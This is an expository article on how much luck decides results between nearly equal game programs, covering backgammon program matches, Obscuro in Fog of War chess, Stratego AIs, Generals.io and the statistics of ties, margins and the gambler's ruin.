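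Rollouts let people grade a program's play move by move. The error rate is the total equity a player gave up through mistakes, divided by the number of real decisions. Players often use a version called the performance rating, which is 500 times the average loss per decision, so lower is better. PlayStrategy's *play and analyse backgammon with gnubg* classes ratings under 2.5 as "Super Grandmaster", its top band for humans, and ratings above 22.5 as beginner.

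An error rate depends on which program marks the moves. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* warns that if a version with no look-ahead marks a game between itself and a version that looks two turns (plies) ahead, it will wrongly rate the weaker version as the favourite, because that version's moves match its own. As with AIVAT, the luck-adjusted result doesn't have this bias.

### Matches between nearly equal programs

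In one early test, GNU Backgammon 0.13 played 100 matches to seven points against Snowie 4 and won 56 to 44. Backgammon Galore calls the score convincing but reports that, after an adjustment for luck, the two programs were "exactly the same strength".

Two equally strong programs would finish a 100-match series at least as far apart as 56–44 about 27% of the time. The number of wins has a standard deviation of five, so 56 is only 1.2 standard deviations above the expected 50.

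In 2007 Torsten Schoop ran a much larger contest in which four programs played each other. Each pair played 1,000 matches to 25 points. The scores below come from Mueller (2007), and the last column gives the chance that two equal programs would finish at least that far apart:

| Winner | Loser | Score | Chance between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | Snowie | 511–489 | 51% |
| GNU Backgammon | BGBlitz | 519–481 | 24% |
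| BGBlitz | Snowie | 504–496 | 82% |
| BGBlitz | Jellyfish | 534–466 | 3% |
| Snowie | Jellyfish | 572–428 | under 0.001% |
| GNU Backgammon | Jellyfish | 593–407 | under 0.001% |

Jellyfish was clearly the weakest, but nobody could confidently rank the other three. Mueller calculated about 92% confidence that GNU Backgammon was better than Snowie. This is too high, because the calculation compares the lead of 22 matches with 15.8, the standard deviation of the number of wins. The lead has twice that standard deviation, since each match that goes the other way changes it by two. In the discussion that followed, which Mueller quotes, the GNU Backgammon developer Joseph Heled was stricter, saying the numbers showed GNU Backgammon to be better than Jellyfish "but nothing more". If GNU Backgammon would win 51.1% of such matches against Snowie, confirming its advantage would take about 7,900 matches.

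Shorter contests are even less informative. A few weeks earlier, BGBlitz had won the gold medal at the Computer Olympiad by beating GNU Backgammon 2–0 in matches to 15 points, according to a mailing-list post by motiv4u (2007). If BGBlitz had a 48% chance in each match, as in Schoop's contest, it would win both about 23% of the time. BGBlitz's developer had written that the first match at the previous year's event was "largely determined by the dice" (BGBlitz's *olympiad 2006* (2006)).

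Michael Depreli avoided this problem by comparing programs on their errors instead of their wins. Backgammon Galore's *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes how he took 500 games between two programs, had several programs analyse every position, and rolled out the positions where the programs disagreed. In the first study (2005), GNU Backgammon 0.14 gave up 11.0 points through errors, Snowie 4 gave up 12.5 and Jellyfish 28.7.

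The second study (2010) used 500 games between Snowie 4 and GNU Backgammon 0.14 and rolled out 4,903 decisions. XG took part in the analysis for the first time:

| Program | Look-ahead or method | Points lost through errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XG | Short rollout of each move | 16.4 | 0.43 |
| GNU Backgammon | 4 plies | 29.1 | 0.76 |
| XG | 2 plies | 35.7 | 0.93 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2 plies | 42.4 | 1.10 |
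| Snowie 4 | 2 plies | 45.0 | 1.17 |
| BGBlitz | 2 plies | 66.6 | 1.73 |

At equal look-ahead, GNU Backgammon lost 2.6 fewer points than Snowie over the 500 games. The study scored each program on the decisions of both sides, so in a real contest, where each plays one side, the gap would be about half that, or 0.0026 points per game. The winner of each game gains at least one point, so the standard deviation of a single result is at least 1. Confirming such a small edge from the score alone would take more than half a million games. When asked who had won the 500 games, Tom Keith, who runs Backgammon Galore, replied that it was perhaps better not to know, because the programs were so close that luck would completely determine the result.

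Depreli's method has a different weakness, because its rollouts also contain errors. A 2012 update scored the programs again using rollouts by a stronger version of XG. By this standard, the GNU Backgammon rollouts used to judge the programs in 2010 would have lost 6.3 points, while the new XG lost 4.2 at its best setting.

Backgammon Galaxy, an online playing site, reached the same limit more recently when it compared programs' estimates with deep rollouts by both XG and GNU Backgammon in 1,721 positions. XG's estimates were off by an average of 0.035 to 0.038 points when it looked three plies ahead, and GNU Backgammon's by 0.037 to 0.043 when it looked four plies ahead. XG's strongest setting was off by about 0.022, but the two sets of rollouts differed by 0.017, so the comparison can do little to rank the best settings. The site considers the differences between top programs too small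 to measure reliably by having them play each other.

Developers are still improving the programs. In February 2026 BGBlitz (2026) released a test version with a new neural network, TachiAI VI, which its developer calls the first new superhuman backgammon AI of the decade. In 20 matches to five points, its performance rating, which is zero for perfect play, averaged 0.42 when looking two plies ahead and 0.29 when looking four plies ahead, far below the 2.5 of the best humans. Whittington (2026) announced Backgammon-NN in *New Release* in July 2026. It is another program that learned from random beginnings by playing millions of games against itself. The best programs have little room left to improve, so matches between them should depend more and more on the dice.

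### What match length and the doubling cube do

Tournament players compete in matches to a set number of points, and a longer match gives a small advantage more games in which to tell. Online sites use a rating formula that captures this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher and the match is to *N* points, the better player's chance of winning is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*√*N* / 2000))

Backgammon Galore tabulates the results:

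| Rating advantage | 1-point match | 7-point match | 25-point match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| 300 | 58.5% | 71.4% | 84.9% |

An advantage of 100 rating points is worth roughly 0.2 points per game, according to an estimate by David Montgomery that the site quotes. A player with that advantage wins barely more than half of one-point matches but nearly two thirds of 25-point matches. A player rated 300 points lower than the opponent still wins 29% of seven-point matches, so the 1979 victory over the world champion proves little. When the ratings are equal, *D* is zero and match length drops out of the formula, so each player has a 50% chance at any length.

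The square root in the formula is open to doubt. A message in the discussion that began with *Circular Circus* (MK, 2023) reproduces a 1998 study by Jim Williams of about 40,000 matches on an early internet server. Williams found that skill mattered no more in three-point matches than in one-point matches, and only slightly more in five-point matches. In 2023, Chow discussed another set of 19,000 matches, in which length seemed to matter little between five and 17 points. This may be because errors barely affect the chance of winning a match until it is nearly over.

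OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, which draws on a much larger collection of 3.3 million matches, shows that longer matches do help the better player. A player whose performance rating is 10 points better wins between 59.7% and 73.4% of the time, depending on the length of the match. The formula may still exaggerate the size of this effect.

The doubling cube could weaken the effect of match length because it makes matches shorter. A match to 15 points can end after a single game if the players have doubled the stakes to 16. The cube also gives players more decisions to get wrong. In the same discussion, Axel Reichert reported a test in which GNU Backgammon played against itself at two settings, "Expert" and "Casual player", until the expert had won 1,000 points. The casual player won 321 points without the cube, and 312 with the cube if it moved its checkers casually but handled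 doubles like an expert. When it also handled doubles casually, it won 103.

Between equal programs, neither side has an edge in those decisions, so the cube's only remaining effect is on the swings. Janowski and Kazaross present a table, calculated mostly from rollouts, of how likely each of two equal players is to win from any score. If the first game ends in a gammon after one double, the winner gets four points and then has a 76% chance of winning a match to seven, or a 63% chance of winning a match to 25. One lucky game matters less in a longer match, but more lucky games can follow, and the table gives each side exactly 50% whenever the score is level.

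Replacing this kind of table with a more accurate one is about the smallest improvement anyone has tried to measure. Backgammon Galore reproduces an estimate that a program with the better table would win 50.04% of 11-point matches against an otherwise identical program. Confirming that through play would take about six million matches.

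## Fog of War chess and Stratego: hidden pieces without dice

Unlike backgammon, Fog of War chess hides most of the enemy's pieces and has no dice, so any luck has to come from the players' own choices. Since equally strong programs nearly always draw at ordinary chess, comparing the two forms of chess is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on how hidden information affects a game.

### How the rules differ from chess

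The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because Fog of War chess also changes some of the rules that cause draws. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. In Fog of War chess, the player who causes stalemate wins, because the opponent usually has to move the king to a square where an enemy piece can capture it.

Ordinary chess also stops when neither side has enough pieces to force checkmate, for example when one player has a king and a knight and the other only a king. Fog of War chess lets these endings continue, and Zhang and Sandholm consider a king and knight strong against a lone king. The game is still drawn if the same position occurs three times, or if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Since neither player can see the whole board, a game can end this way without either being certain that a draw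 was coming.

These rules must account for some of the gap in draws between the two games. Measuring how much would require matches under Fog of War rules with every piece visible, which nobody seems to have run. But Zhang and Sandholm report that most games are decided when one side loses material because it did not know where the opponent's pieces were, so hidden information is probably the main cause of the gap.

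### Obscuro against itself

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, is the first superhuman player of Fog of War chess. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. It also won 97 of 100 games against other people, and none of these 120 games was a draw. For each move, the program works roughly as follows:

1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen so far. There are about 17,000 on average, and sometimes a million.
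2. It picks a few hundred of these at random and builds a game tree from them. The tree includes what the opponent might believe about Obscuro's own pieces, which makes bluffing possible.
3. It looks for a near-equilibrium of this tree with a version of CFR, the regret method that poker programs use, and keeps extending the tree until time runs out. Stockfish estimates the value of the positions where the tree stops.
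4. It chooses at random among at most three moves, and only if the calculation suggests that mixing is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability.

A version that allowed more randomness in the last step scored only 30% against the normal one, probably because a rushed calculation gives some probability to bad moves.

Obscuro then played 10,000 games against itself at five seconds a move. White won 4,935, Black won 3,442, and 1,623 were draws, so 84% of the games were decisive. White scored 57.5%, a little more than its score of about 55% in ordinary chess.

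If two copies of Obscuro alternate colours, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.92 points, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. This is much closer to a coin toss than to a game between equal chess programs. After 100 games, one copy would typically be about nine points ahead of the other.

Chess programs draw more as they get stronger, so one might expect the same here. Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against versions of itself with half the thinking time, in matches of 10,000 games:

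| Seconds per move | Wins with more time | Draws | Losses with more time | Score with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 5,162 | 943 | 3,895 | 56% |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 5,031 | 1,231 | 3,738 | 56% |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 4,923 | 1,503 | 3,574 | 57% |
| 1 against 1/2 | 4,617 | 1,566 | 3,817 | 54% |
| 2 against 1 | 4,589 | 1,561 | 3,850 | 54% |
| 4 against 2 | 4,463 | 1,530 | 4,007 | 52% |
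| 8 against 4 | 4,501 | 1,482 | 4,017 | 52% |
| 16 against 8 | 4,448 | 1,563 | 3,989 | 52% |

Draws rose from 9% to 15% at first. They then stayed at 15% or 16% while the thinking time grew another 32-fold, even though the benefit of extra time kept shrinking and the two sides became more nearly equal. A version with 16 seconds a move would lose a 20-game match to the version with eight about 36% of the time and tie about 9% of the time. Confirming that the 16-second version is better would take around 1,500 games.

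Obscuro does not play perfectly, and nobody knows how often two perfect players would draw. The plateau could reflect a limit of the program, which evaluates positions with a function made for ordinary chess, rather than a property of the game.

### Why a predictable player would be in full view

In poker, each player is dealt hidden cards before anyone acts, so a player can follow a fixed plan and still have secret cards. In small poker endgames, some fixed plans are close to optimal. In Fog of War chess, both players know where every piece starts, so a player's pieces are hidden later only because the opponent doesn't know which moves that player made.

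Zhang and Sandholm argue that a player who never randomises, and whose strategy the opponent knows, gives up all secrecy. The opponent could work out every unseen move and in effect play ordinary chess, while the predictable player would still be guessing. Zhang and Sandholm expect any competent opponent to win quickly from there. The argument depends on the opponent knowing the strategy, which is easy to imagine when a program plays a copy of itself.

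Obscuro therefore varies its play from the first move. As White, it opens with the queen's pawn 66% of the time and the pawn in front of the queen's bishop 30% of the time. As Black, it chooses each of four replies more than 15% of the time.

Because the players make random choices, one of them sometimes guesses wrong. Ten of the 10,000 games lasted six moves or fewer, and all ten ended when a queen captured a king along a diagonal that the losing player had left open. In the shortest, White moved the bishop's pawn and Black moved the queen's pawn, opening a path from White's queen to Black's king. White moved the queen out to attack the king. Black could not see the queen and pushed the pawn again, and White took the king.

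This looks like a blunder, but Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these games were probably part of optimal play. In this opening, White can threaten either the king or the pawn, and Black has no move that deals with both. The following table simplifies the situation and uses made-up values for White, where +1 is a certain win and 0 an even game:

| | Black guards the king | Black guards the pawn |
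|---|---|---|
| White attacks the king | 0 | +1 |
| White attacks the pawn | +0.2 | 0 |

If Black always guarded the king, White would always attack the pawn and gain 0.2. Black does better by guarding the pawn one time in six. White then averages 1/6, or about 0.17, whichever piece it attacks. White also has to attack the king one time in six, or Black could ignore that threat.

One game in 36 therefore ends at once when White captures Black's king. Black still played correctly in those games, because never taking the risk would give worse results on average. Leaving the king unguarded is a kind of bluff, and a player whose bluffs are never called is probably bluffing too rarely.

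Bluffs also occur later in the game. In another of the 10,000 games, White captured with a bishop on a square it knew Black was defending. Nothing protected the bishop, but Black could not safely take it because, as far as Black knew, White's queen might have been behind it.

### The bishop check that wins half the time

A losing player can also use hidden pieces to gamble. Zhang and Sandholm show an endgame in which White is slightly behind in material, and they assume for simplicity that White knows where every piece is. White gives up a rook to draw the black king onto a particular square. White's bishop can then attack the king from either of two directions, and Black cannot see which.

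No reply protects the king against both attacks. If White picks a direction at random, White wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. When the attack fails, White is behind by the equivalent of three pawns and will probably lose. In ordinary chess, Black would see the bishop and move out of its way.

The sacrifice is probably White's best move against a perfect opponent, because it turns a worse position into an even chance. Against a much weaker opponent, White would do better to play on and wait for a mistake. Obscuro does not model its opponents, so it makes the same choice against everyone.

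Something similar happened in the match against the top-ranked human. Obscuro had fallen behind, so it sent its queen on a long route around the edge of the board, leaving its own king undefended. The human could easily have blocked the attack or taken the king if they had seen this, but they did not, and Obscuro won. According to Zhang and Sandholm, stronger players still make such losing guesses, but they limit the danger to themselves and push their opponents into riskier positions.

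### King against king

The simplest ending, king against king, shows that hidden information can let luck decide a game and can also lead to a draw. The position is an automatic draw in ordinary chess, but in Fog of War chess one king can still capture the other.

A king sees only the squares next to it. If a player moves their king next to the enemy king, the opponent will see it and capture it. So a king wins by waiting two squares away, out of sight, until the other king moves next to it.

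Zhang and Sandholm analyse the ending assuming both players know where the kings start. Suppose Black's king can move to either of two adjacent safe squares. Black picks one at random and then moves back and forth between them forever. If White's king comes close enough to threaten one of the squares, half the time Black's king is already there and captures White's king. White gains nothing on average from approaching, so Black can always secure at least a draw.

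At the edge of the board, Black may have no such pair of squares. Suppose that Black's king is in the corner, on the square a8 (chess players letter the columns from a to h and number the rows from 1 to 8). White's king is nearby, on b6, c6 or c7, and it is White's turn. Black's king will have three squares to choose from, a7, b7 and b8, and White's move determines which of them is safe:

| White's king moves to | Squares where White could capture | Safe square for Black |
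|---|---|---|
| a6 | a7, b7 | b8 |
| b6 | a7, b7 | b8 |
| c7 | b7, b8 | a7 |
| c8 | b7, b8 | a7 |

From any of the three starting squares, White can reach at least one square of each kind and chooses between them at random. Black cannot see White's choice and has to move, since players may not pass. Whichever square Black picks, White wins immediately at least half the time. If Black survives, White still has the better position, so White's expected value is above +1/2 (counting a win as +1).

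White also has an advantage whenever its king stops Black's king from leaving the edge immediately. If Black plans to step off the back row on a later move, White can guess the most likely square and wait two rows below the edge, out of danger. If the guess is right, White wins. Otherwise, White retreats and draws.

If Black instead always stays on the back row, the king shifts one column each move, so White knows it is on one of four squares. White can step directly in front of the least likely square, which holds the king at most a quarter of the time. White loses if the king is there and otherwise can chase it down. That gives White at least three wins for every loss, or an expected value of at least +1/2.

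### Stratego

In Stratego, a war-themed board game, each player knows where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10-by-10 board, and then the players take turns moving one piece. Most pieces have a rank. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both leave if their ranks are equal.

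Bombs cannot move, but they destroy any attacker except a low-ranking piece called the Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move. If neither player can move, the game is a draw.

In Stratego, the opponent's pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. In 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced DeepNash, a program that learned the game from scratch. Its developer, DeepMind (2022), announced that the program had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

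That result was important, but it did not show that DeepNash was better than the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

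The Stratego program Ataraxos is clearly superhuman. It learned by playing about 160 million games against itself, which cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. Before each move, a third network predicts what the hidden pieces are, and the program uses these predictions to simulate about 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each. It then raises the probability of the moves that led to better positions on average and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

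In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran called the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, and he could prepare between games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship and lost the other two.

### Why the better Stratego player sometimes loses

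Sokota and colleagues chose a long series partly because luck matters more in Stratego than in chess. Stratego players have to randomise so much that competent players beat top ones more often than they would at chess. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up in the world championship, told them that margins between the best humans are very small because players have to take risks.

The risk in a single attack is easy to calculate if the target is equally likely to be any of the opponent's 40 pieces. A Major, the fourth-highest of ten ranks, would defeat 27 of them, lose to ten and remove both pieces in the other three cases. Attacking could be the right decision even though the Major would lose a quarter of the time. In ordinary chess, both players can see what a capture will lead to, at least for the next few moves.

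Some apparent luck is skill. Players said Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky", because it always had the right pieces in the right places and its gambles kept paying off. Human players found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements, and it used some bluffs that humans consider far too risky. A player who hides information well makes opponents guess wrong more often, which feels to them like bad luck.

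Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with only eight pieces a side, seems to leave even more to chance. Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos there in four 50-game series, the first three without the search before each move:

| Version of Ataraxos | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg (ranked fourth) | 29 | 4 | 17 |
| Without search | Sébastien Crot (ranked third) | 36 | 2 | 12 |
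| Without search | Pim Niemeijer (ranked first) | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 |

The program won every series but lost 64 of the 200 games. Even with search, it scored 67% against Niemeijer, compared with 85% in the full game. Its 26–21 win over him is weak evidence that it was the stronger player, because two equal players would finish at least that far apart more than half the time. The 31–14 result is much stronger evidence, because equal players would finish at least that far apart less than 2% of the time.

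The two versions of the game differ in more than length. Niemeijer had also played 50 games against a similar program before the last series, so his experience may explain part of his better score. Still, a shorter game gives the better player fewer decisions in which to recover from one wrong guess. Draws made up 7% of the Barrage games, compared with four of the 20 full games, though 20 games are too few for a reliable comparison.

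### When caution leads to a draw

Four of the 20 games were draws, far more than luck alone would produce in backgammon or poker, because Stratego players can refuse to fight. On Strategus, the site that hosted the match, a game is a draw after 200 moves without a battle. According to Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos is more willing than humans to accept such a draw in the opening, when advancing would have a negative expected value. This happened in the 11th game against Niemeijer.

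If advancing wins 40% of the time, loses 50% and otherwise draws, its expected value is −0.1, while waiting for the draw gives zero. A program that only maximises its average result will wait, even though advancing has a good chance of winning. Humans may find this unsatisfying, and perhaps dislike draws enough to gamble.

Both sides can be in this situation at once, even in a zero-sum game. If White loses 0.1 on average by attacking, Black gains 0.1, but only if White attacks. Black may lose just as much by attacking first. The game can therefore end in a standoff without either side being timid or making a mistake.

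The rules of Stratego make it plausible that the attacker often faces this kind of disadvantage. A battle reveals both pieces, so even an attacker who wins gives up the secrecy of a valuable piece. Moving a piece also shows that it isn't a Bomb or the Flag, while a player who waits reveals nothing. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* notes that players can often gain an advantage by having more private information than the opponent, even with fewer pieces on the board.

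The best evidence of mutual caution between equals comes from Ataraxos playing against itself. Sokota and colleagues report that these games are much longer than games between humans and end in a draw much more often. They were training games, in which a draw was declared after only 100 moves without a battle, so the draw rate would probably be different on Strategus.

Programs trained with the shorter limit played better than those trained with the 200-move limit, even in games with the 200-move limit. Sokota and colleagues suggest that the shorter limit discouraged dawdling, which made the training games more useful.

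Ataraxos is also good at rescuing draws from bad positions. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses the opponent's pieces to slow them down. A losing player may therefore aim for a draw in Stratego instead of gambling on an attack, which is what a losing player would do in Fog of War chess.

### Generals.io: a game that punishes waiting

Generals.io is an online war game in which waiting puts a player at a disadvantage. Each player controls an army on a grid and tries to capture the enemy's base, called the general. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them, and both move at the same time, every half second. The only chance move comes at the start, when the server randomly generates the map and the starting positions.

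*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings. Over two months, it won 946 rated games and lost 201. The player whom the community regards as the best ever won 67 of 256 games against it, or about a quarter. Players rated below 80, who are much weaker, won 12% of theirs.

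Straka and colleagues do not report how often the program wins, loses and draws against itself. They report only that its self-play games average about 730 turns and that a game counts as a draw if it reaches 2,048 turns. Given that average, fewer than 36% of the games could have reached the limit, because the other games also took turns. A substantial share of games between equal copies could still be draws.

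The rules seem to favour decisive results. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 games from the public ranking ladder to test their simulator, and every one had a winner. Of these games, 6,236 ended with the capture of a general and the other 3,764 with a resignation. Most were presumably between people of unequal skill, so they are only indirect evidence about equal programs.

The rules make standoffs rare. Every 50 turns, each player receives one extra unit for every square they own, so a player who stays at home while the opponent expands will soon face a larger army. A public scoreboard shows both players' total land and army, so the weaker side can see that it is falling behind. Early advantages also tend to grow, because each captured square adds to the next round of reinforcements.

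### Which rules lead to luck and which to caution

Hidden information by itself does not determine whether a game will have a winner. A player deciding whether to attack or wait will compare the two, and the rules affect both sides of the comparison:

| Game | What an attack reveals or risks | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess | The attacker sees the target but may not see what defends it | Nothing directly, but an unseen attack may be coming |
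| Stratego | The attacker doesn't know what the target is, and the battle reveals both pieces | Nothing, and a draw follows after 200 moves without a battle |
| Generals.io | The attacker may not know the size of the defending army, and leaves the base less protected | The opponent may gain land and reinforcements |
| Poker | A bet can run into a stronger hand | The forced bets |

In Fog of War chess, secrecy often helps the attacker. Players can see a piece they are about to capture, but its owner may not see the attacker. One unseen move can capture the king, so staying still is dangerous. In Stratego, secrecy helps the defender, because an attacker has to reveal its own piece to strike an unknown one. Programs for both games conceal their plans and randomise their moves, but Fog of War chess mostly produces winners, while Stratego produces more draws between equal programs than between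 humans.

This account is an inference from the rules, and researchers have not tested it by changing one rule at a time. The closest test is the change from 200 moves to 100 in Ataraxos's training, which affected the quality of play. A direct test would train two copies of a program on Stratego with a single rule change, such as a small penalty for every turn without a battle, and then count the draws. If the programs are cautious because waiting has no penalty, even a small one should eliminate most standoffs.

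The king-against-king ending supports the same explanation without any change of rules. When a king has two safe squares to wait on, the other king gains nothing by approaching, and the game is a draw. A king at the edge of the board may have nowhere safe to wait, and since it cannot skip a turn, the result can depend on a single guess.

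## When luck evens out and when it accumulates

A king-against-king ending can depend on a single guess, but most contests consist of many smaller events, such as thousands of poker hands, in which good and bad luck partly cancel. Whether the remaining luck produces a winner depends on how the rules combine those events into one result.

### The paradox of skill

The usual way to separate skill from luck starts with how widely results vary among many players. FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill* gives a formula from the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, where variance means the square of the standard deviation:

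variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Suppose every team in a league plays 100 games. If every game were a coin toss, the teams' win percentages would have a standard deviation of five points, or a variance of 25. If the actual win percentages have a standard deviation of ten points, their variance is 100, so luck explains a quarter of it and skill the rest. If the teams then become more alike and the standard deviation due to skill halves, the variance due to skill falls from 75 to about 19. The variance due to luck stays at 25, so luck now explains 57% of the total.

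As players improve, luck matters more to who wins, which Mauboussin calls the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he credits the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no major-league baseball player had batted over .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould concluded that all the players had improved and the differences between them had narrowed, so extreme averages became rarer.

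Marathon times fit the same pattern. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus skill in investing* (2012), Mauboussin found that the gap between the Olympic champion and the man in 20th place shrank from 40 minutes in 1932 to nine in 2008. The smaller gap suggests that the runners' abilities have converged, but it doesn't measure luck.

The paradox is about luck's share of the variation, and it assumes that the amount of luck stays the same. But in chess, luck has less effect on each game as programs improve, because they draw more often. If two programs drew every game, there would be no variation for skill or luck to explain.

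*Ludometrics* (2018) defines luck as the part of the results that a player's regular level of skill does not explain, whether it comes from dice or from the players' own unpredictable choices. By this definition, wrong guesses in Fog of War chess are luck. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) adds a third component for rock-paper-scissors patterns, which can make results lopsided even between players with equal ratings.

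In most sports, the closeness of the competitors seems enough to explain upsets. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a model to estimate separately how many distinct levels of ability a competition has and how often a much weaker competitor wins anyway. Sports and games mostly had few levels and little sign of upsets beyond those expected from close ability. Human and animal social hierarchies had many levels, but even a clear underdog often had some chance of winning.

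### Many even contests

Suppose two equal sides play *n* independent contests, each decided by a coin toss. The gap between their numbers of wins has a standard deviation of √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a share of all the contests. After 100 contests the gap is typically around ten wins, or 10%, and after 10,000 it is around 100 wins, or 1%. Luck works the same way in a long poker match, where the gap in total winnings tends to grow while the average gap per hand shrinks.

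Which of the two numbers matters depends on the rule for winning. If a simple majority is enough, somebody nearly always wins. If one side needs at least 60% of the contests, a long series nearly always ends without a winner:

| Contests | Exact tie | One side has a majority | One side has at least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 8% | 92% | 5.7% |
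| 1,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | less than one in a billion |

A match can go to whoever wins the most contests, or only to a player who wins at least 60% of them. Over ten contests the two rules agree, because the smallest majority is six. Over 100 contests decided by fair coin tosses, the majority rule produces a winner 92% of the time and the 60% rule only 6% of the time.

Requiring a fixed lead in wins has the opposite effect. To finish 20 wins ahead over 100 contests, a side must win 60, and the chance that either side does so is 5.7%. The chance rises to about 55% over 1,000 contests and about 85% over 10,000. A longer struggle between equals is therefore more likely to produce a winner if victory requires a fixed lead, and more likely to end in stalemate if it requires a large share of the contests.

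Requiring a side to win a set share of contests can also hide a real advantage. A side with a 55% chance of winning each contest would win at least 60% of them in about 18% of 100-contest series, but in fewer than one in a thousand series of 1,000. Under a simple majority rule, the better side would almost always win the longer series. This is one reason for Mauboussin's advice that favourites should simplify a contest and underdogs should complicate it.

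Organisers can choose how much luck to allow. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes plans for a chess contest between language models, with a knockout for spectators but a final ranking based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models. A model with a 60% chance of winning each match, whoever the rival, would win a three-round knockout only 22% of the time, but it would win more than half of a 100-match series against any one rival about 97% of the time.

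### A required margin in real poker matches

Poker researchers at the University of Alberta used a margin of this kind in 2007, when their program Polaris played a duplicate match of limit hold'em against a team of two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Card Player's *Humans Still Masters of Computer Poker* reports that each session had 500 hands and that a side had to finish at least 25 small bets ($250) ahead to win it.

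The humans lost the first session by $70, which counted as a draw. They lost the second by $925, then won the last two by $820 and $570. They finished $395 ahead, but the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* states that the 3,990 hands showed no statistically significant difference in skill.

Based on the luck left over in Bowling and colleagues' duplicate matches, we estimate that two equal sides would draw about a third of such sessions under this rule, finishing within 25 small bets of each other.

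Polaris won the 2008 rematch by three sessions to two, with one draw. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* lists one session that the humans won by 25.5 small bets, half a bet more than the limit for a draw. Over all six sessions, Polaris finished 195 small bets ahead. By the same estimate, equal sides would finish at least that far apart about one time in six, so the margin rule did not remove luck from the overall result.

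The organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition have sometimes ranked programs while noting that the order might be due to luck. In the 2014 results, the University of Alberta marked the no-limit programs Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot as "not separated by a statistically significant margin".

### Long leads between equals

Even when two sides are equal, the lead usually doesn't change hands regularly. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) models the score difference as a random walk, meaning that it moves up or down at random with each score. In this model, when the sides are equal and the game is long, one side leads at least 90% of the time in about 41% of games, and each side leads between 40% and 60% of the time in only about 13%.

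The last change of lead is also most likely to come near the start or end of a game. If it comes early, one side leads for the rest of the game and can look superior even if the two sides are equal. Clauset and colleagues tested these predictions on about 40,000 American football, ice hockey and basketball games, and the predictions fitted basketball best. In one of those games, the Denver Nuggets led the Chicago Bulls for 2,601 of 2,880 seconds and won by a single point.

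### The gambler's ruin

A fixed number of contests can end in a tie, or with a lead too small to be meaningful. Two players can avoid both by playing until one is broke. In the version called the gambler's ruin, they repeatedly toss a fair coin, and the loser of each toss gives the winner one unit. The game ends with probability one, because eventually one player will win enough tosses in a row to take everything.

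Because the coin is fair, a player's average holding never changes. Suppose one player starts with *a* units and the other with *b*. At the end, the first player has either all *a* + *b* units or nothing. If the chance of having them all is *P*, the average final holding is *P*(*a* + *b*), which must equal the starting *a*. So:

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each player wins in proportion to its starting stake, and equals with equal stakes each win half the time.

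A similar argument gives the expected length. If a player has gained *x* units, the next toss changes the gain to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1, and the squares of these average *x*² + 1. Each toss therefore adds 1, on average, to the square of the gain. If both players start with *a* units, the game ends when the gain is +*a* or −*a*. Its square is then *a*², so the game takes *a*² tosses on average. University of Pittsburgh's *Gambler ruin* gives the example of a game with 50 units each, which takes an average of 2,500 bets.

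Individual games vary widely around that average. When each player starts with 50 units, half of the games end within about 1,900 tosses, but about 11% last more than 5,000. With unequal stakes of *a* and *b* units, the average length is *a* × *b* tosses, so a game between players with 1 and 99 units lasts 99 tosses on average, although half of these games end on the first toss.

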